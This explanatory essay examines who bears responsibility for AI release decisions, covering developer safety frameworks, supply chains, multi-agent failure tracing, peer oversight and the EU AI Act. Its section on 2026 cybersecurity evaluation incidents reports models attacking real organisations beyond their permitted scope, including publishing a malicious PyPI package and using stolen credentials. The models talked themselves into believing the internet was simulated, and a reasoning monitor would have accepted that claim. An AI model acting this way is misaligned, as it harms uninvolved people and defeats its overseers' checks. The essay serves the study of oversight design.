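The release panel is hypothetical. The largest AI developers describe a different process in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing severe risks. Experts advise, and a few senior people decide. This makes it easier to name someone responsible for a release. But other companies supply a model's data, test it, build products on it and deploy them, and harm can come from how these contributions combine.

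### Who decides on a release

Under the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans. The table compares this procedure with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

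| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, other staff and sometimes outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary in one kind of case |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints | The board |
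| Google DeepMind | The staff who prepare the safety case | A company council, such as the AGI Safety Council | The framework names nobody |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. Both the trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Otherwise, the two executives decide and then inform the trust and the board.

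Anthropic and OpenAI therefore specify who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic's policy gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and an officer, but has no rule for when they disagree. If each can refuse, both are responsible for any release, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is only a senior adviser.

A vote like the release panel's is most likely at Google DeepMind, where a council must find the safety case adequate for each dangerous capability level a model has reached. The company's framework does not specify how the council votes. If council members voted on each safety case separately, they could approve a model that most of them would hold back. But a rule that requires every safety case to pass is monotonic, so if the council used ordinary majority voting, someone on it would still be responsible under Duijf and Van De Putte's theorem.

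Parts of Anthropic's policy also work like a decision function. The company counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Suppose three assessors voted separately on the two parts of the second test. One thinks the pace has doubled but attributes this to extra computing power, another thinks automation is driving progress but that the pace has less than doubled, and the third accepts both parts. Each part would win a majority, so the panel would find that the model had crossed the threshold, although only one assessor thinks so. Anthropic avoids this by leaving such judgments to its executives.

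The policy requires Anthropic to get an outside review if a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each declare, without the others' agreement, that the omissions are that serious. If all four wrongly fail to do so and no review takes place, each is responsible even under the strict test, because each could have forced a review alone.

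Anthropic's earlier policies relied more on fixed rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes a board member contrasting the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The change makes responsibility clearer, because an executive who exercises judgment can't blame the outcome on a rule. But it also removes a constraint on executives who face commercial pressure, and victims may care more about that constraint than about knowing whom to blame.

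Outside reviewers have much less control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, an independent evaluator. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in this position are responsible for the quality of their advice, but they can't stop a release.

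The person named as the decider can still have an excuse if careful experts reasonably reach a false conclusion, which would leave an epistemic void. Anthropic's policy makes it harder to claim ignorance, because at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But these safeguards apply only to decisions within one company.

### When no single company controls the result

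A hypothetical clinic uses an AI tool to suggest drug doses. A data supplier sold medical records to a developer, which trained a model on them, and a software company, the integrator, built the tool around the model. The supplier controls what is in the records and how well it documents them, and the developer controls the training and general testing. The integrator chooses the tool's instructions and checks. The clinic decides which patients the tool is for and whether staff review its suggestions.

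Suppose the tool recommends an adult dose for a child. The supplier had stated that its records came from adults, and the developer had advised customers to test each medical use. The integrator tested the tool only on adults because the clinic treated only adults at the time. The clinic later began admitting children and assumed the tool would work for them. Each company can point to something another could have done, but the clinic is at fault because it changed the tool's use without checking, so there is no responsibility void. The case would be closer to a void if the integrator had mistakenly but honestly assured the clinic that the tool was suitable for children.

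If every company had a good excuse, could the supply chain as a whole be responsible? *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (Stephanie Collins, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of group by how organised they are. Members of a diffuse group have neither a common goal nor a procedure for deciding together. Members of a teleological group pursue a common goal but have no such procedure. Only an agential group has one, which lets the group act as an agent.

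Most AI supply chains are not agents. Contracts connect the supplier to the developer and the integrator to the clinic, but nobody can make a decision for all four. The chain has no beliefs or goals of its own, so it cannot meet List's conditions for responsibility. A collectivist who clears every reviewer on the release panel can still blame the company. In the supply chain, a collectivist can blame any of the four companies for its own part, but if some blame still seems to be missing, there is no larger agent to bear it.

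Collins's earlier work on "collectivisation duties" offers a partial answer. When unorganised people could prevent a harm by organising, each may have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. For the clinic's suppliers, this could mean agreeing who tests the tool when its use changes. A company that ignored an obvious need for such an agreement would be at fault even if it did its own job well. The idea resembles Shi's higher-order responsibility, since people are blamed for leaving nobody in a position to act.

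This duty is greater for companies with more influence. A small data supplier may not know who uses the model, but a large developer can make testing a condition of access. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power or their job because they worked on one component of a larger system. Even when this accurately describes an engineer's job, it is a poor excuse for a company that divided the work so that nobody examined the whole system.

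### Finding the agent that caused a failure

A failure can be hard to trace even when one company runs the whole system. In a pipeline of AI agents, each agent uses what earlier ones produced, so the mistake that causes a failure may come long before anything visibly goes wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The highest accuracy that automated methods achieved was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

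Methods soon improved. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) prompts a model to infer what caused a suspicious step, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. It found the decisive step in 47.5% of failures from automatically generated systems, compared with 16.7% for its baselines, and in 29.3% of failures from hand-built systems, compared with 12.1%. These 2025 results do not show how well the newest models can do.

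The annotators had already identified a decisive error in each log, so a missed answer on this benchmark shows that responsibility was hard to trace, not absent. This is the problem of many hands rather than a responsibility void like the one on the shutdown panel.

Responsibility can seem to disappear if an error counts as decisive only when correcting it alone would have prevented the failure. Suppose one agent copies last year's sales figures into a report and the next converts them at the wrong exchange rate. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave the total wrong, so neither is decisive. Under Braham and van Hees's NESS test, both mistakes are causes because each was enough to make the total wrong. An investigator who concluded that no agent had caused the failure would be mistaking a limit of the decisive-error definition for a responsibility void.

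If AI agents can't bear responsibility, an investigator who correctly traces a failure to one still has to ask who chose that agent, what testing had revealed about it, and whether anyone should have checked its work.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

A series of accidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests involved both a supply chain and AI agents that worked unsupervised for hours. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, known as the flag. Irregular, a security company, built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

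Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. A fuller account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and added a fourth:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
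- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically. It searched for alternatives, broke into unrelated organisations' systems and stopped after recognising a real company.
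- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Several contributors could have made a difference.

| Contributor | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | That its exercises set capable models to attack a target; it did not realise that the internet was open or that the fictional name matched a real domain | Block and test outside connections; repeat the name check before each run |
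| Anthropic's evaluation staff | That the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards; they did not realise that the internet was open | Verify the isolation; list the permitted targets; let models abort; monitor runs live |
| Anthropic's training staff | That earlier models had shown milder forms of the same behaviour | Fix flawed training environments sooner; test models on exercises with no permitted solution |
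| The models | That the prompt ruled out internet access, and that much of what they saw suggested otherwise | Check where they were; stop when in doubt |
| The organisations they attacked | Nothing about the tests | Use stronger passwords and close exposed access points |

The attacked organisations are the easiest to clear of responsibility. Their weak security made the break-ins easier, but someone who leaves a door unlocked isn't to blame for a burglary. Two of the organisations didn't notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

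Irregular, the vendor, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers checked the fictional company name but missed a little-known domain that matched it. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and it says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run. This helps explain why nobody spotted the intrusions in the logs, but not why nobody tested the connection beforehand.

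Rarity is also a weak excuse when testers run so many simulations. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about four intrusions.

Anthropic failed in a similar way. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent months strengthening security elsewhere but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

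The best argument for a void starts with what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Each may have thought the other had made sure the environments were sealed, a mistake like that of Duijf's two footballers. If both beliefs were justified, the result would be an epistemic void.

But either company could have found the problem by testing a connection from inside the environment. Skipping that test was clearly dangerous, because the exercise consisted of telling a capable model to attack. Irregular also says that realistic evaluations sometimes need controlled internet access, so the two companies had a particular reason to confirm the internet setting for each exercise. Irregular now plans a clearer process for doing so.

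Both companies are responsible under the avoidability test and the strict test. Irregular could have cut the connection, and Anthropic could have refused to start until someone had verified that the environments were isolated. Either step would have prevented the intrusions whatever the other company did, and neither required dishonesty. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

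### What the models add to the explanation

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the models between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. It later withdrew this judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their task.

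The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

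Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with changes, which is a practical way to look for a decisive error. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that it might be, but did not significantly change what it did. When a line was added stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

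The replays also help show which precautions would have mattered. A reminder not to touch systems outside the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suggested in July that a list of permitted targets in the opening prompt might have kept the model from going online. But an instruction from the start of the run might have had little effect once the model was hundreds of actions into an attack.

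An option to abandon the task would have helped the internal research model. When Anthropic changed the model's instructions to offer a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Without the command, it stopped attacking in only 5.5% of replays that started from the point where it had originally recognised a real company. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been partly luck, and the design of the exercise influenced the outcome more than the original transcript suggested.

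The models' failures probably leave no gap in responsibility, given the companies' own faults. Two of Himmelreich's conditions for a gap are met if the models can't be responsible, since a human tester who uploaded malware after seeing so many signs that the registry was real would be seriously at fault. His remaining condition is that nobody else is fully responsible for the harm, and the incidents probably don't meet it. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models. It did not foresee how severe they could become, but testers isolate an unreleased model because they don't yet know what it will do.

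The people who trained the models are harder to blame. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments, and Anthropic suspected that such flaws had contributed to the incidents. But its September investigation found no single root cause, and biased reasoning had not become more common during training. The reviewers may have made a mistake that had little to do with these break-ins.

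A separate case suggests that the models would still contribute to the problem if the misconfiguration were fixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. These testers knew about the connection, so the question was whether they had limited and supervised it well enough.

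The misconfiguration incidents were ordinary shared fault between two companies, made worse by known weaknesses in the models, rather than a responsibility void. It remains unclear who was at fault within each company, because the published accounts do not name the people who set up the network or decided that isolation needed no separate check. Some of them may have followed instructions that they had good reason to trust. But someone decided how the companies would divide this work, and an investigator with access to their records could ask who. Responsibility therefore exists, although outsiders cannot currently trace it.

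Tracing can also fail when a model's account of its own behaviour misleads the investigator. Anthropic later tested a type of monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's claim to be working inside a simulation. So a complete log is not enough if the people or models reading it accept the agent's explanation.

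Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible, since a company that waits to settle its share of the blame may leave the danger in place. But taking on all the prevention work doesn't make Anthropic the only company at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and Irregular confirms that one of its evaluations affected several customers. If Anthropic alone changed its procedures, other developers could still receive a badly isolated test.

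### When blame falls on the nearest person

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

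One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the control room's design had given them misleading information. Like the captain of the Herald of Free Enterprise, the operators had to act without reliable information about a critical fact.

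The person nearest the accident may also be partly at fault. In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, US safety investigators found that the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber, which was testing the self-driving car, for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her fault doesn't explain why Uber's safety plan depended on one person staying alert through long periods with little to do.

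In the cybersecurity incidents, the engineer who chose the fictional company's name would be the most obvious candidate for this kind of blame. That choice led Opus 4.7 to a real target, and a more careful search might have found the matching domain. But the name would have been harmless in a sealed environment, and it had nothing to do with the package on PyPI. Making this small mistake doesn't make the engineer responsible for a system that depended on nobody making mistakes, so it would be wrong to blame them for all the incidents.

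Blame can shift to a model in the same way. Irregular is right that the models attacked the real domain without being instructed to, but their instructions did tell them to attack a company of that name, and the environment gave them a route to the wrong one. Anthropic's finding that the models were reckless helps explain the attack, but both companies could still have done just as much to prevent it. If anything, a company that knows its model may ignore warning signs has more reason to check the connection before the test begins.

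## Decision procedures and legal rules that leave someone responsible

After the cybersecurity incidents, Irregular planned a clearer process for confirming the internet settings of its exercises. An organisation could go further and design its procedures so that someone is responsible for every decision they produce. Braham and van Hees prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that under any such procedure, either one person dictates the decision or the members can end up responsible for different parts of it.

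### The limit on every design

Their theorem concerns three properties that a procedure might have:

- Non-dictatorship: nobody can force whichever outcome they like.
- Completeness: for every feature of every outcome the procedure produces, at least one person is responsible.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

A feature is something that is true of some possible outcomes but not all of them. Formally, it is any non-empty subset of the set of possible outcomes *X*, other than *X* itself. Braham and van Hees keep their earlier definition of responsibility, under which a person is responsible for a feature if they helped to cause it and had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential. They assume here that all alternatives are reasonable, including untruthful votes.

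Their example is an economics department choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department's hiring a man, but not for its hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

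The theorem is that any complete and uniform procedure with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. The argument uses the idea of "backing" an outcome, which means taking the action that most favours it. Braham and van Hees assume that backing *x* is also the best way to avoid the feature "not *x*", so someone who backs *x* is never responsible for "not *x*". In a complete and uniform procedure, anyone responsible for one feature of the result is responsible for all of them. Someone who backed *x* and lost is therefore responsible for no feature of the result.

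If everyone backs *x*, the result must be *x*, since any other result would leave nobody responsible. Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has at least two members. One of them, *i*, backs *y*, the rest of the group backs *x*, and everyone outside it backs *z*. For the same reason, the result must be *x*, *y* or *z*. Braham and van Hees show that if people get their way while everyone else backs something different, they could have got it whatever the others did.

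- If *x* wins, the group could have forced *x* without *i*, so it was not the smallest.
- If *z* wins, the outsiders can force *z*, which is impossible when the group can force *x*.
- So *y* wins, and *i* can force *y* alone.

Next suppose *i* backs *x* while everyone else backs *z*. The others cannot force *z*, because *i* can force *y*, so *x* wins and *i* can force *x* alone. That contradicts the assumption that the smallest group had at least two members. Each outcome therefore has a single person who can force it, and that person is the same for every outcome, because two people cannot each force a different outcome.

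The theorem does not apply when the only options are to release a model or block it. With two possible outcomes, each has only one feature, so responsibility for it cannot fragment. But most companies have a third option, such as a limited release to selected customers. Suppose A, who chairs the panel and breaks ties, votes for a limited release, B for a full release and C for a block. The panel releases the model to selected customers, and one of them uses it to hurt someone. B, but not C, is responsible for outsiders having the model. If the harm comes instead from refusing the model to a hospital that needed it, C, but not B, is responsible for the restriction.

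Braham and van Hees would rather accept this than the alternatives. A dictatorship loses other members' knowledge, concentrates power, and gives no one else an occasion to take responsibility. Voids let culpable managers escape responsibility, whereas people responsible for a serious harm have a reason to prevent it from happening again. Braham and van Hees also partly retract their earlier view that voids hardly matter. They now find their arguments for it unconvincing outside committees, and mention a coordination failure among Indian sharecroppers that the economist Samuel Bowles considers a source of poverty.

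Fragmentation is often harmless, since it reflects what each person did, but it also creates problems. If B and the chair both owe compensation, someone has to decide how much worse it is to be responsible for every feature than for one, and anyone who wants to avoid paying can dispute the answer. Members who had equal influence before the vote can end up with unequal responsibility after it. People can also become responsible for results they detest. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes there. On this account, Nader's voters in those states were responsible for Bush's victory because they could have voted for Gore. If they had, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat.

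The theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation. It doesn't establish how often this happens, so a company can still prefer one procedure to another.

### Voting on the release itself

The obvious fix for the release panel is to have A, B and C vote on the release and record their findings separately. They would then block the model unanimously. With two options, every decision has majority support. Everyone who votes for the decision is responsible for it under the avoidability test, since voting the other way could only have helped to avoid it. So if reviewers vote honestly, they are responsible for exactly the decisions they support.

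Under the strict test, however, every decision still leaves a gap, because the three reviewers vote at the same time.

The main drawback of a direct vote is that the panel can reach a verdict without agreeing on a reason, so the team that built the model may have to fix three things that most of the panel thinks are fine. That is tolerable when the alternative is a dangerous release. The drawback is more serious on the shutdown panel, where each reviewer names a different party as the only one able to shut the system down. A direct vote there approves the deployment unanimously, which removes the void. But at least two of the reviewers are wrong about who can shut the system down, so in an emergency the staff may call a company that can't help.

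### Showing the reviewers what their findings imply

A company that wants findings as well as a sensible verdict could keep the votes on the criteria and add a second stage, in which the reviewers learn that their findings imply a release and can revise them.

If they can revise only the findings, this helps less than it seems. A still thinks that the safeguards work, B still thinks that the capabilities are low, and neither has learned anything about the model. But each member now knows that they can block the release by switching a single vote, provided that the others don't change theirs. The panel would then report that the model fails a criterion that two of its members privately believe it meets. Nehring worries about findings like this, which merely rationalise a verdict, and Dietrich and List show that many aggregation rules reward this kind of misreporting.

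It would be better to leave the findings as they are and then ask the reviewers whether they confirm the release, with a majority needed to go ahead. A, B and C would all refuse, and none of them would have to say anything false. This second stage removes the excuse that Pettit gives them, because a reviewer who confirmed a release they thought was wrong could not claim that they were only answering honestly.

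Mohsen and Naumov point out that comparing ballots to find the best effort makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, so the avoidability test has to apply to the confirmation vote alone. Under that test, everyone who confirms a release is responsible for it, as with any vote on the verdict. The strict test fails for the same reason as before.

The panel still has to explain why it refused a model that passed every criterion. It can say that each reviewer found a different fault or conclude that the company's policy leaves something out. Either answer takes time. A second stage also exposes the reviewers to each other's views, and when copies of one model discuss a case, they can shift together without a good reason. The company should therefore keep the original ballots so that an investigator can tell whether a reviewer changed their mind or gave in.

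### Letting one objection block

If confirmation has to be unanimous, any reviewer can prevent a release whatever the others do, so all three are responsible for every release under both tests. The order in which they speak makes no difference because, as Jiang and Naumov observe, people who can each prevent an outcome when everyone acts at once can still prevent it when they act in turn.

Under the strict test, however, often nobody is responsible for a refusal. Only an elected dictator could close the responsibility gap for both releases and refusals. A company that fears dangerous releases much more than unnecessary delays may be content to close it for releases alone.

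Letting a single objection block a model means that some good models will be blocked. In tests of AI judges, single-objection rules caught more mistakes than majority voting but also raised more false alarms. A veto also lets one careless or hostile reviewer block any model, which creates pressure to appoint reviewers who seldom object. If that happens, people are still responsible under the rule, but it no longer protects anyone.

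### Naming someone who can overrule the panel

A company can also treat the panel's result as advice and let a named executive decide, as the largest developers more or less do. The executive could have prevented whatever happens, so someone is always responsible under both the strict test and the avoidability test. Responsibility can't fragment either. This procedure is a dictatorship in Braham and van Hees's sense, even if the executive nearly always follows the panel.

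If the panel's report on our model contains only its three findings, that capabilities are low, safeguards work and monitoring is adequate, an executive who trusts it has a good excuse for releasing the model. If the reviewers have good excuses too, there may be an epistemic void at the top of the company. The executive loses that excuse if the report also states that all three reviewers would refuse. The executive therefore needs to see how each reviewer voted as well as the panel's findings.

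A duty to give written reasons helps for a similar reason. It shows what the executive relied on, so that others can judge whether relying on it was reasonable, though it gives the executive no more power. It also makes it harder for a company to appoint someone who signs whatever they are sent. An executive with fifty cases a day and no time to read them would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they had little real control over.

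People may not want to be the named decider. Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019), in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions*, argue that one strong motive for deciding in groups is to lighten the burden of individual responsibility, because sharing a hard decision reduces regret, punishment and stress. If so, some organisations will prefer panels partly because they protect their members from blame. A named decider lacks that protection and may become too cautious.

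### Changing the decision function

The designs so far change who votes on what. A company can instead rewrite its decision function so that each criterion always counts in the same direction, which rules out voids under the avoidability test.

The safeguards rule approves a model only if there is no legal obstacle and the safeguards are strict exactly when the model is hazardous. The company could instead approve any model that faces no legal obstacle and either has strict safeguards or poses no hazard. Strict safeguards would then always favor approval, and a hazard would always count against it. However, the panel would sometimes approve a harmless model with strict safeguards, which would annoy its users.

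The three-way rule, under which mixed findings go to senior management, needs an extra question: "Should management decide this case?" If a majority says yes, the panel escalates the case. Otherwise it releases a model that meets all three criteria and rejects any other. A yes to a given question now never counts for a decision in some cases and against it in others, so someone on the panel is responsible whatever the panel decides. The drawback is that a worrying mixture of findings no longer reaches management unless a majority of reviewers votes to send it there.

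This kind of repair can be purely formal, however. Suppose the shutdown panel approves a deployment if at least one party can shut the system down, rather than exactly one. This rule is monotonic. But still only one reviewer in three says that any given party has this power, so the panel still rejects a deployment that all its members favour. The reviewers now count as responsible, because each could have reported that all three parties have the power, though none of them believes that. The new rule therefore fills the void only by making the reviewers responsible for not lying. The release panel's rule was monotonic all along, and its case shows that this kind of responsibility does little to help the people harmed. Monotonic rules are a sensible minimum, but they work best together with a direct vote on the result.

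### What the designs do to the error rate

Suppose again that each reviewer is right about each criterion 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that a reviewer approves a model is then 0.8³ = 51.2% if the model is sound, and 0.8² × 0.2 = 12.8% if it fails one criterion. The table compares the designs under these assumptions, with honest reviewers who vote simultaneously and do not change their minds.

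| Design | Result for the model that A, B and C each doubt | Always someone with the power to prevent a release? | Sound models released | Models failing one criterion released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the criteria only | Release | No | 72% | 8.3% |
| Majority vote on the release | Block | No | 52% | 4.5% |
| Votes on the criteria, then majority confirmation | Block | No | 52% | 4.5% |
| One objection blocks | Block | Yes, every reviewer | 13% | 0.2% |
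| One reviewer decides alone | Block | Yes, that reviewer | 51% | 12.8% |

Under the avoidability test, all five designs leave someone responsible for every release. They differ in who is responsible and in how often a release is a mistake. Majority confirmation has the same error rates as a direct vote because two reviewers who favour a release must both have passed every criterion.

Responsibility is clearest when a single reviewer decides, but this procedure also releases the largest number of unsafe models. An executive advised by a panel should do better, but only by listening to the panel. Letting any one reviewer veto a release blocks almost all unsafe models, but also seven out of eight sound ones. If reviewers make the same errors, as AI models do, their objections would overlap more, so the veto would block fewer sound models than the table suggests, but also fewer unsafe ones.

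### Peer oversight

A panel of AI agents that carry out a task together may have no single moment of decision at which to add a vote or a veto. Mohsen and Naumov propose a standard for such systems called peer *k*-oversight, which a procedure meets if at least *k* agents are responsible, under the strict test, for every harmful outcome.

In the main example, a company has six factories around three lakes. The factories discharge a pollutant one after another, each into one of the two lakes it borders. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four discharge into it. If a single AI agent chooses for every factory, it can always spread the pollutant evenly, so it alone is responsible if fish die, but there is no backup if the agent is unreliable.

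The company could instead give one agent the first and fourth factories, another the second and fifth, and a third the remaining two. After three discharges, either each lake has one portion and none can reach four, or one lake has two. In the second case, the two factories that could still bring that lake to four belong to different agents, and either agent can save it by discharging elsewhere. Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die.

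Two agents are enough to achieve this if one chooses for the first three factories and the other for the last three. The first agent can put one portion in each lake, and then no lake can receive more than two other portions. The second agent can do the same with its three. So each can guarantee from the outset that the fish survive.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that this is general. If some way of distributing control gives *k*-oversight, then some way of distributing it among only *k* agents does too. Their proof scores every decision point by how many wrong turns still separate it from harm:

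1. Harmful endings score 0, and so do points from which harm is already unavoidable.
2. An unscored point scores 1 if some choice there leads to a point that scores 0, or if every choice there leads to a point that already has a score.
3. The same step gives the points that score 2, then 3, and so on. Points from which harm cannot follow have an infinite score.

No choice lowers the score by more than one, and every decision point offers at least one choice that doesn't lower it. If the starting point scores at least *k*, the company gives agent 1 all the decision points that score 1, agent 2 all those that score 2, and so on up to *k*. To reach harm, the process must pass through each of these scores, and each time the agent in charge could have refused to take the step that lowered it. If the starting point scores less than *k*, no distribution of control will work. The algorithm runs in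 time polynomial in the number of decision points, and it allows the process to contain loops.

To test this on the release panel, suppose three ballots on the criteria are cast openly, one after another, and a release is the harm to avoid. If the first ballot passes every criterion, the second turn scores 1, because another such ballot makes the release certain. If the first ballot fails any criterion, the second turn scores 2, because the last ballot can still fail the same one. The last turn scores 1 whenever the result is still open, and the starting point scores 2. So two people can be responsible for every release, but no distribution of these ballots could make it three.

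The algorithm gives the ballots to two reviewers, D and E. D casts the first. If D fails the model on any criterion, D also casts the second; otherwise E does. E always casts the last. D can block any model by failing it twice on the same criterion. E can do the same if D's first ballot passes the model on every criterion, and can otherwise block it by joining D's objection on the last ballot. Each reviewer therefore has a veto. This gives every release a second responsible person, but the company no longer gets a third opinion.

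### What peer oversight assumes about the agents

The agents in this model act in turn and know everything that has happened so far. Many real agents work in parallel or see only part of the record, and an agent that doesn't know a lake is nearly full can't use its power to save it.

Mohsen and Naumov present *k*-oversight as a defence against error-prone agents, and against up to *k* − 1 rogue agents acting together. This defence works only if the other agents are competent in different ways. Two copies of one model count as two agents, but Li and Hai found that repeated runs of the same model gave almost identical votes. If both copies misjudge how much a lake can take, the fish die even though two agents are responsible. The company would have done better with agents from different developers, or with a person in one of the roles.

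The formal model also treats every move that prevents harm as acceptable. In the factory example, discharging into another lake has no downside. On the panel, E may be able to block a release only by marking the AI model as failing a criterion that E thinks it meets. An agent that prevented harm by blocking everything would be useless but would still satisfy the definition.

Finally, someone has to be able to bear the responsibility. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. In the example, one company owns all six factories and runs every agent. If responsibility passes to the owner, two-oversight provides two chances to stop the harm, but only the company answers for it. Two-oversight is still worth having as a safety measure. Mohsen and Naumov compare it to separation of duties in information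 security, where different people must carry out the critical steps of a process, and suggest requiring more oversight for more serious harms.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Passing responsibility to owners and manufacturers is largely a matter for the law. The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. It distinguishes between providers and deployers, which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains as developers and users of AI systems. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions and choose who oversees the system.

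Article 14 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this job to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the strict test, someone is then responsible for what the system does, because a named person can overrule it. A human reviewer would not have this authority if two models could outvote them.

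The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Either can prevent the action by refusing to confirm the match, so the rule is a legal form of peer two-oversight.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. The later date would probably apply to the hypothetical clinic's dosing tool. From then on, a clinic would breach a legal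 duty if it used a tool on children when the instructions limited it to adults.

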